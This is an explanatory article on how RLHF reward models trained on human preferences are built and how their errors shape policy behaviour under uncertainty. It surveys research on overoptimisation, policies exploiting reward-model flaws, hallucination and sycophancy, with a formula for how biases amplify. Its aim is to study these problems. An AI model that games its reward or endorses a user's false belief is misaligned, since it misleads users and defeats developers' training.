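# How reward models trained on human preferences shape model behaviour under uncertainty

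## From human comparisons to a reward model and a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers, so that it replies to a question instead of adding to it. In RLHF, which comes next, people read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the language model until its answers score well on the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this sequence widely known in 2022, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, treats it as the standard pipeline.

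Developers use a second network, the reward model, because training the language model takes far more judgements than people could supply. Once the reward model exists, developers train the language model on estimates of what raters would prefer instead of asking the raters, and the language model learns any mistakes in those estimates.

Preference data are the records of what people chose. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before this stage of training. The learned reward is the reward model's score, and the true reward is what the developers wanted that score to measure, which they cannot observe directly.

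### One prompt, two answers

Liu and colleagues take their running example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on answers from 21 language models. One participant asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and it is good to check the latest sources. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer.

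The record contains the prompt, the two answers and a mark showing which answer was preferred, but not why. GPT-4's preferred answer was correct (Zuma had left office in 2018), but it was also longer and more cautious, and the mark doesn't distinguish among these qualities. Only the other comparisons in the dataset can do that. If the correct answers there also tend to be longer, the data can't distinguish a preference for correctness from a preference for length.

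Collecting comparisons is practical because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with the same main title as the survey. Raters often mark their preference on a scale, with five steps and a tie in the middle or eight steps and no tie, but reward model training commonly keeps only the direction, so slight and strong preferences count equally. The chosen answer is the better of those on offer and may still be wrong. A rater shown two wrong names for the president could still produce a usable record.

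Lambert also warns that biases in the data pass easily to the final model. Raters give too much weight to an answer's opening, length and formatting, and they favour answers that agree with the user. On this last bias, he asks whether the person who wrote the prompt should be the one who judges the answers, a question he traces to John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

### The Bradley–Terry model

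Developers often build the reward model out of a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place one that outputs a single number, so that the network, given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, returns a score $r(x,y)$. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison:

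$$z = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other one, $z$ the difference between their scores, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single comparison the loss is

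$$L = -\log \sigma(z)$$

If the reward model, early in training, scores "Jacob Zuma" half a point above the Ramaphosa answer, it gives the participant's choice a probability of 38%, for a loss of 0.97. The update raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other, in proportion to the probability that the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 62% here, and would be under 5% if the chosen answer were already 3 points ahead. All scores come from the same set of weights, so the update also changes the scores of answers that nobody has compared, including others that end with a reminder to check the news. This makes the reward model useful, but it also leads the model to reward things that no rater asked for.

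The formula contains only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 points to every answer to the South African question would leave every predicted choice the same, because the 100 cancels in the subtraction. The data therefore fix the rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a published recipe from Amazon for training a model with open components, reports the average scores that an openly available reward model gave to answers in several sets of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, an early collection of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, the answers that raters had preferred averaged −4.23. In a set from the Arena website, where visitors compare chatbots, even the rejected answers averaged 12.08. The paper cautions against ranking the datasets by these numbers, because the scores have no common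 zero point.

Because the reward scale has no fixed zero, no score marks the point below which a model that is unsure of its answer would do better to decline. A reward model can rank "I don't know" against other answers to the same question, and raters' habits in such comparisons determine how high that answer ranks.

### Updating the policy

With the reward model in place, the developers look for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high score without moving too far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

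$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second contains the KL divergence, the average over the policy's own answers of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

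If the policy could take any shape at all, the problem would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times an exponential of its reward. The constant that the preference data did not determine cancels here too, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor. An answer with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

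Suppose the reference policy answers "Jacob Zuma" 60% of the time and gives the Ramaphosa answer 40% of the time, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 64% of the time. This rises to 83% with β = 0.5 and to 99.99% with β = 0.1. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 1-point difference means that raters prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, so with a small β the policy almost always gives an answer that raters prefer only 73% of the time. This is welcome here, but the same thing happens when the extra point comes from an answer's length.

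Liu and colleagues write τ for this β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in that paper means stronger optimisation.

Training only approximates the solution. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable in small steps. Most early systems used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each step. Chang and colleagues use a later algorithm, GRPO, which compares each answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt. If two of eight sampled answers name Ramaphosa and score above the average, the update makes the words in those two answers more likely.

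Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw $n$ answers to a prompt and return the one with the highest score. The effect depends only on how the answers rank, and Shapira and colleagues derive it exactly. Let $U$ be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that score no higher than a given answer. Ignoring ties, best-of-n multiplies that answer's probability by $n\,U^{\,n-1}$. With $n = 16$, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes about 16 times as likely, while one in the middle becomes about one two-thousandth as likely. Raising $n$ therefore acts like lowering β in training, and it carries the same risk, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the reward model overrates.

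Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy to the preference data in one step, without training a separate reward model. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is an implicit reward. DPO therefore still assumes that one score explains the raters' choices.

### Three things that can be uncertain

The word "uncertainty" covers several conditions in this pipeline, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

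The policy may lack the fact it needs to answer a question. For example, if a user asks who the South African president is a week after a change of government, a model whose training text ends before the change can only give an old name, guess a new one or say that it may be out of date. The reward model scores each of these replies by how closely it resembles replies that raters liked, without looking up the answer. The PRISM comparison is a poor guide to how it would score them, because the answer with the caveat in that comparison was also the correct one.

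A reward model may have to score an answer unlike any in its training data. Suppose the preference data held only short replies, and the policy now produces a page-long, footnoted table of every South African head of state. An ordinary reward model still returns a single number, with no margin of error. Statisticians know how to compute confidence intervals for Bradley–Terry scores when the items form a fixed list, such as the players in a league. According to Liu and colleagues, this is substantially harder for a language model's open-ended answers, and valid methods for them remain largely undeveloped.

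Raters may also disagree. One may welcome a reminder to check the latest sources, while another finds it annoying. Collecting more labels would measure the split more precisely without removing it. The basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one reward function, which in effect averages over them. An even split therefore produces a reward difference of zero, as if every rater had been indifferent. Some researchers give each rater a reliability parameter that multiplies the reward difference. This helps with careless raters, but it treats a rater who holds a minority view much like one who wasn't paying attention.

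Extra comparisons of unusual answers would help the reward model score the table of presidents, but they would not give the policy facts missing from its training text. Developers would still have to decide whose preferences about caveats to follow.

### Two ways of leaving the training data behind

A reward model is most reliable on prompts and answers similar to those in its preference data. If the prompts change, a model trained on everyday chat may have to score answers to legal questions, or to instructions with a dozen interlocking conditions. Chang and colleagues saw a possible example of this problem when they tried different sets of prompts with one reward model. On the broad and complex prompts of HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from NVIDIA, the learned reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. They also excluded prompts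 that required tool use, since the reward model could not reliably judge whether an answer met complex constraints. The difficulty of the HelpSteer3 prompts may explain the policy's decline as well as their novelty does.

Optimisation can change the answers a model gives even when the prompts stay the same. Raters compared answers from an earlier set of models. Training then shifts the policy towards answers that score well, which may include answers that were rare in the comparisons or absent from them. Liu and colleagues stress that a reward model can predict existing labels accurately and still fail on these answers, because accuracy on held-out comparisons does not measure how well the model scores the answers that optimisation will favour. Errors that cancel out on average do not cancel out when training selects for the highest scores. If training runs far enough, the true reward can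 fall while the learned reward still rises, which is called overoptimisation.

For this reason, Lambert recommends collecting comparisons on answers from the current family of models, and collecting them again as the model changes. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. Lambert says even a small contract for preference data costs about $500,000, and many teams, including Chang and colleagues, use an off-the-shelf reward model instead. Chang and colleagues' final stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but none of the dataset's answers, so the policy generated every answer that the reward model scored during training.

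### Where preference-trained rewards are still in use

By 2026, learned preferences were one of several sources of reward. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable or rubric-graded rewards as a standard stage of training. A checkable reward comes from a program that runs the model's code or compares its result with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers write a rubric by splitting answer quality into explicit criteria, and a language model then grades the answer on each one.

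Shapira and colleagues observe that when a reward meant to track correctness favours wrong answers, the fault is a badly specified check, which can be fixed. But when a reward trained on human preferences favours wrong answers, it may be accurately reproducing what the raters preferred.

Developers still use preferences to train models on tasks that have no test for a correct answer. The *Rufus-Air* recipe has eight stages, with mathematics and code near the start and RLHF last. Chang and colleagues chose that order to reduce the time the policy spends training against the reward that is easiest to game. The RLHF stage raised the model's win rate on a creative writing benchmark, judged by another language model, from 38.6% to 53.0%. The other scores monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

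NVIDIA's recent models also keep RLHF, but they use a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about the candidate answers in writing before it scores them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports training one on human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and Arena, and cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry models. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) follows a similar recipe and has its reward model compare every pair of answers that the policy produces for a prompt. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) first uses reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then uses RLHF to train a specialised chat model from which the final model learns. NVIDIA enlarged the reward model because it had found that larger policies increasingly exploited the weaknesses of smaller reward models.

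DeepSeek has moved furthest from conventional single-score reward models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops them even for tasks that are hard to check. Rubrics guide the training data, and the policy network itself serves as the generative judge. The developers still use human annotation, but only what they call a minimal set.

Companies that do not release their models disclose less. OpenAI's May 2025 account of its process, quoted by Willison (2025), describes fine-tuning on model answers followed by reinforcement learning with "reward signals from a variety of sources". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the texts in the training corpus. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other models.

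## How a reward model scores answers unlike its training data

When a reward model scores a kind of answer that no rater has compared, the score depends on which features the model used to predict raters' choices during training and on what it learned in pretraining.

### Features that occur together

Suppose raters care only about quality, and in every recorded pair the better answer is also the longer one. Suppose too that the reward model simply adds up the two features, so that the difference in score between two answers is

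$$\Delta r = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta \ell$$

where $\Delta q$ is the difference in quality, $\Delta \ell$ the difference in length, and $a$ and $b$ are weights that training has to find. If both differences equal 1 in every pair, the data determine only the sum $a+b$. Raters who pick the better answer 88% of the time push the sum to 2, and a model with $a=2$ and $b=0$ then fits the records exactly as well as one with $a=0$ and $b=2$. Now give both models a pair in which the better answer is one unit shorter. The first model predicts that raters will pick it 88% of the time, the second 12%.

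A million more pairs of the same kind would not favour either model. In this toy case, the initial weights determine which model training produces. The two features always take the same values, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference $a-b$ keeps its initial value.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the general problem as one of causal inference. The pair of answers corresponds to a medical treatment and the rater's choice to the outcome. Developers need to know how the choice would have changed if, for example, one answer had been shorter but otherwise the same. They can learn this from the records if every combination of the features that matter to raters has some chance of occurring. No method can separate the effects of two perfectly correlated features, and separating those of strongly correlated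 ones takes a lot of data. In one of the paper's examples, work-related questions tend to draw formal answers, so the data contain few informal answers to them and little evidence of whether raters would mind one.

Another problem is that the same people often write the prompts and judge the answers. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model that has no information about the rater may learn to reward jargon, even in answers to patients. This is another reason to ask, as Lambert does, whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers.

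Length is the best-known confounded feature, but developers can't just remove its influence, because it carries some information about quality. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment that tested two ways of weakening the link between reward and length. Both lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where raters preferred the longer answer. A summary should also be more concise than a story, so no single weight on length would be correct for every task.

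Comparisons help when they separate quality from features that usually accompany it, such as length. When a rater marks two equally good answers of different lengths as a tie, that is evidence that length alone does not make an answer better. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) selects ties by how much they reduce reliance on such features. Simply adding more comparisons helps less. In simulated robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) raised the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 and found that ordinary reward learning soon stopped improving, because the extra examples reinforced the same misleading features. A method that also learned from stated reasons for the choices made better use of the additional data.

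Even on its own training data, a reward model may rank many pairs against the raters. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a small open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, a collection of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. It used GPT-4 Turbo to label the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature added to the score. Harmlessness, an intended feature, added 2.09 points on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2, and eloquence, an unintended one, added 0.81. The reward model disagreed with the raters on 26% of the pairs. Some of that disagreement probably reflects noisy labels, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the raters on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with them both before and after training on the dataset. But label noise does not explain why rewriting entries in a more positive tone often made the disagreement worse.

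### What reward models memorise and what they over-apply

A reward model can predict a recorded choice because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorised that particular pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separate the two with a measure called counterfactual memorisation. For each pair, they compare the probability that reward models give to the rater's actual choice when the pair was in their training data with the probability when it was not:

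$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If models trained on a pair assign the rater's choice an average probability of 95%, and models not trained on it assign an average of 40%, the pair scores 0.55. A pair that both groups predict equally well scores zero.

The experiment used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment, a later dataset in which every answer comes from the same Llama model. For each dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, and they held out all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn that user's tastes from the rest. Accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one pass through the data, but they trained for three to make memorisation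 easier to see. The final models correctly predicted 63% of choices in PRISM and 69% in Community Alignment. Automatic tools then labelled each answer for 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and a small network estimated which features were associated with memorisation.

In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote the answer mattered most. The reward models had learned to give high scores to the style of language models that raters liked on average, and had memorised the cases where a rater departed from that average. They did much worse on such cases when they had not seen them in training, especially if one of the least popular models was involved. In the comparison about the South African president, a reward model could predict the participant's choice by recognising GPT-4's style, with no information about Cyril Ramaphosa. A reward model that did this would also tend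 to overrate a wrong name given in the same style. *CHARM* (2025) addresses a related fault, in which reward models score the answers of particular language models too high or too low compared with the votes those models receive on Chatbot Arena. Further training on preference data calibrated against the votes improved the reward models' benchmark results, while training on uncalibrated data helped little or not at all.

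Community Alignment has no differences in authorship for a reward model to exploit, but Verhoeven and colleagues found another trace of how its developers built it. Reward models predicted the choices of people with at most a secondary education unusually badly unless the models had trained on those people's data. These users did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the organisers designed to bring in people with less education.

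The reward models also over-applied simple rules. They relied more on length and complexity when scoring unseen pairs than when scoring pairs from their training data. They favoured the longer answer by default and memorised the exceptions. In PRISM, the most heavily memorised pairs were typically ones in which the rater had chosen a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also generalised readily to pairs where the rater preferred the more compliant answer, but had to memorise pairs where the rater preferred a refusal or, in PRISM, a disclaimer. Such a model has learned that raters preferred particular refusals and caveats, but little about when they would prefer a new one. If it scores "I don't know" in the same way, it will undervalue abstention on questions outside its training data.

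Much of the memorisation was of the strongest preferences, though these are often the easiest to predict. An ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and reserve memorisation for the close ones. In PRISM, the training loss required a wider score gap for stronger preferences, which may partly explain this pattern. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term.

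These results come from a reward model with one billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis on a model with three billion parameters, using fewer training runs. The results correlated strongly with the first set, and the same groups of features mattered. The larger model memorised slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusion about models above ten billion parameters, and their results are associations based on only five held-out runs per pair.

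### Scores for claims the reward model cannot check

Style gives a reward model something to go on when it lacks the knowledge to judge whether an answer is right. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the score in such cases. Their hypothesis is that a network which can't tell its unfamiliar training examples apart will lower its loss by making one guess for all of them:

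$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the training label of example $i$. If correct answers are labelled 1 and incorrect ones 0, the best single prediction for the unfamiliar examples is the share of them labelled 1. After training, the network outputs that same prediction for unfamiliar inputs.

Kang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice examination, and TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the pretrained model did on it. They made two versions of the training data. In both, half the familiar examples were correct answers and half were incorrect. The unfamiliar examples were all correct in the first version and all incorrect in the second. As the test questions became less familiar, the scores moved towards 1 for the reward model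 trained on the first version and towards 0 for the one trained on the second, whether the answers were right or wrong. A reward model's default score for answers to unfamiliar questions therefore depended on how the unfamiliar training examples were labelled. The paper found the same kind of default in policies, where it determined whether a model guessed or abstained.

Errors in the two directions have different consequences for the policy. Kang and colleagues scored long answers by giving 2 points for each true statement and taking away 3 for each false one. Under this rule, adding a statement raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true:

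$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.6$$

A policy that follows the rule learns to leave out doubtful details. But if the reward model scores false statements as true, it adds 2 points for an invented detail instead of subtracting 3, so the policy learns to invent more. If it scores true statements as false, the policy leaves out some true details and its answers get shorter.

Kang and colleagues therefore designed a conservative reward model, which avoids giving high scores to claims it can't check. They trained it on answers from a model with the same pretraining, labelled for accuracy by an automated fact-checker called FActScore. Because the two models have the same gaps from pretraining, the answers on unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong, and the reward model learns to give answers on such subjects low scores by default. For comparison, they trained a standard reward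 model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, also labelled by FActScore. GPT-3.5 can answer some questions correctly that Llama 2 7B cannot, so some unfamiliar statements in this training set carried high rewards.

Unlike the conservative reward model, the standard one greatly overestimated unfamiliar answers. In biographies, the share of true statements was 47% after fine-tuning on example answers, 53% after reinforcement learning with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. In book and film plots, the shares were 45%, 54% and 80%. The two policies trained with reinforcement learning made about the same number of true statements, so the conservative reward model's gain came from making fewer false ones. When asked about the obscure title *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The policy trained with the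 conservative reward model described a series of short films with puppets, and was wrong only in calling them short films.

Two things limit how far this result applies to RLHF. The conservative reward model was trained on answers similar to those it later scored, while the standard one was trained on another model's answers, so closer training data may explain part of the improvement. The labels also recorded factual accuracy rather than human preferences. With human preferences, the default score for unfamiliar claims would depend on how raters judge claims they can't check. If they tend to favour confident detail, the default score would be high.

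Later work on rewards for correctness has found overestimation in some settings and slight underestimation in others. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate how likely a partly finished solution is to end in a correct answer. These models tended to overestimate weaker language models' chances of success, and the errors grew on harder mathematics problems. Recalibrating the estimates brought the average error close to zero. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge that gives a probability of correctness scored 25,600 answers from a policy over 100 training steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, even though the policy's answers kept changing and the judge had not been calibrated on them. An ordinary judge also scored correct answers too low, by about twice as much. Both papers had correct answers to calibrate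 against, but preference data do not provide them.

### Preferences inherited from the pretrained model

Developers build a reward model from a language model that already links some words and ideas more closely than others. In the toy example with quality and length, the starting weights determined whatever the comparisons did not. Two studies from Oxford suggest that something similar happens in real reward models.

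In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. They had each model score every token (word or fragment of text) in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A model built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000 replies, and one built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000. Raters mostly compare much longer answers, so one-word replies show how a reward model scores answers when its training data gives it little direct guidance.

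Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. The one built on Gemma scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mainly to slurs and words for violence. In the one built on Llama, "freedom" scored highest, and many of the lowest-scoring tokens were fragments of program code. The word "homosexuals" scored lower in the Llama-based model than every other token except one of these fragments. Christian and colleagues suggest that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected answers, so the data links these names with the hostility around them.

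Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive a word was, the effect was still significant in five of the ten models when the question was about the greatest thing ever, and in eight when it was about the worst. How common a word is should not affect how good an answer it is, and Christian and colleagues suggest the effect may carry over from pretraining. Vague one-word answers can also earn a high reward whatever the question. Some, such as "depends", scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst.

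The study also compared the reward models with 1.8 million choices by visitors to EloEverything, a website where people rank things, people and concepts. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' rankings and 0.55 with one another. The visitors were not representative of the public and saw pictures beside the names, which may explain some of the gap.

The contrast between love and freedom led to a second paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). It used word lists from psychology for agency, which concerns individual achievement, and communion, which concerns relationships with others. Across 27 prompts about the best thing ever, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on another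 27 prompts about the worst thing. The difference was medium-sized and was already present in the pretrained language models.

To find out what separates the two families, the researchers compared the language models directly. The exact solution for the trained policy can run backwards: for any two models, there is a reward that would turn one into the other. In the notation used for DPO, the reward that turns Gemma into Llama is

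$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. Very rare tokens can produce huge ratios, so the researchers weighted the log-ratio by how likely the two models were to use the token. "Freedom" then scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

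Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap in values narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared at around 100,000. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both of the others with that much data. A wide gap also remained in a published pair of reward models trained on over 630,000 comparisons, although their training method was designed to preserve some of the pretrained model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

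The experiments covered two dimensions of value and mostly one-word replies, and did not include training policies on the rewards, so the effect on a finished assistant is uncertain. But they give reason to doubt that identical preference data will produce equivalent reward models. Averaging an ensemble of reward models built on the same pretrained model would not remove any leaning they share.

### Accuracy on reworded and shifted inputs

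A reward model that relies on surface features should become less accurate when those features change but the meaning does not. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the comparisons in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better. The alterations included paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors, surrounding the text with quotation marks and renaming variables in program code. The study tested ten leading reward models, including three generative ones. Accuracy fell for both scoring and generative models of all sizes, in some cases to below the 50% expected from random choice. The scoring model that was most accurate on the original comparisons lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

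In every pair of solutions to the mathematics problems, the correct one put its final answer in a box and the incorrect one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%, which shows that the high score on the original problems came partly from favouring boxed answers.

To address this, they trained a reward model with an added penalty for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. The table shows how often this model and a standard reward model trained on the same data each picked the better answer.

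| Type of comparison | Standard: original | Standard: altered | With penalty: original | With penalty: altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty made the reward model more consistent, even when inputs were altered in ways quite unlike paraphrase, but it reduced accuracy on every type of original comparison. On altered inputs, accuracy rose three to four points in every category except safety, where it fell two. The training data contained no examples aimed at safety. Accuracy on comparisons only loosely predicts how well a policy will turn out, so Wu and colleagues also used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers. A language model acting as judge preferred the choices of the model trained with the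 penalty in up to 59% of cases.

The type of reward model also affects how well it scores unfamiliar answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with the implicit rewards that DPO uses. On mathematics problems like those in training, both picked the better answer about 97% of the time. On RewardBench's mathematics problems, which the paper treats as a change of wording, the ordinary reward model reached 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%, barely better than chance. When the subject matter changed instead, the implicit reward model did as well as the ordinary one or better.

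## How a difference in reward becomes a change in behaviour

A reward model that overrates some kind of answer affects nobody until developers optimise a policy against it. How much more common such answers then become depends on the size of the error, the strength of the optimisation, and how often the reference policy already gave them. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula that combines these factors to explain sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief because the user holds it, even when it is false. The formula also applies to any other behaviour that one can recognise in an answer.

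### The covariance rule

Take one prompt and one behaviour, such as ending an answer with a reminder to check the latest sources. Let $g(y)$ equal 1 if the answer $y$ contains the reminder and 0 if it does not, so that the average of $g$ over a policy's answers is the share that contain it. The exact solution for the trained policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by a weight, $w(y) = \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by $Z(x)$, the average weight of the reference policy's answers. The share of answers with the reminder after training is therefore

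$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

Subtracting the share before training gives the change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}{Z(x)} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

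The middle numerator is a covariance. It is positive when answers with the reminder tend to have larger weights than the others, and negative when they tend to have smaller ones. Since $Z(x)$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance determines whether the reminder becomes more or less common.

When answers containing the reminder score higher, the reminder becomes more common. The increase is the same whether the reward model favours reminders or they merely tend to occur in answers that score well because they are long or correct. A covariance measured on the reference policy's answers can therefore predict a change in behaviour without identifying the feature that caused it.

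### Changes in the odds

For a behaviour that an answer either shows or does not, the rule becomes simpler. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers that show the behaviour, $m_1$ the average weight of those answers, and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest. If $p^*$ is the share after training, then

$$p^* - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}, \qquad \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{m_1}{m_0}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

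According to the second equation, training multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $m_1/m_0$. If answers with the reminder score exactly 1 point more than the others and the two groups are otherwise alike, this ratio is $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.5, it equals $e^2$, or about 7.4. A behaviour that appears in 30% of answers before training has odds of 0.43. Training raises the odds to 3.17, so the behaviour then appears in 76% of answers. The table gives the share after training for other starting shares and values of β.

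| Share under the reference policy | β = 1 (odds × 2.7) | β = 0.5 (odds × 7.4) | β = 0.1 (odds × 22,026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% | 99.99% |
| 90% | 96% | 98.5% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.5, the same 1-point bias raises the frequency of a behaviour by 46 percentage points if it starts at 30%, but by only 6 if it starts at 1%. This difference comes from the factor $p(1-p)$ in the first equation, which is largest when the reference policy shows the behaviour half the time and shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes certain to show it or not to. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the bias has little effect when the reference policy is confident of its knowledge regardless of what the user believes.

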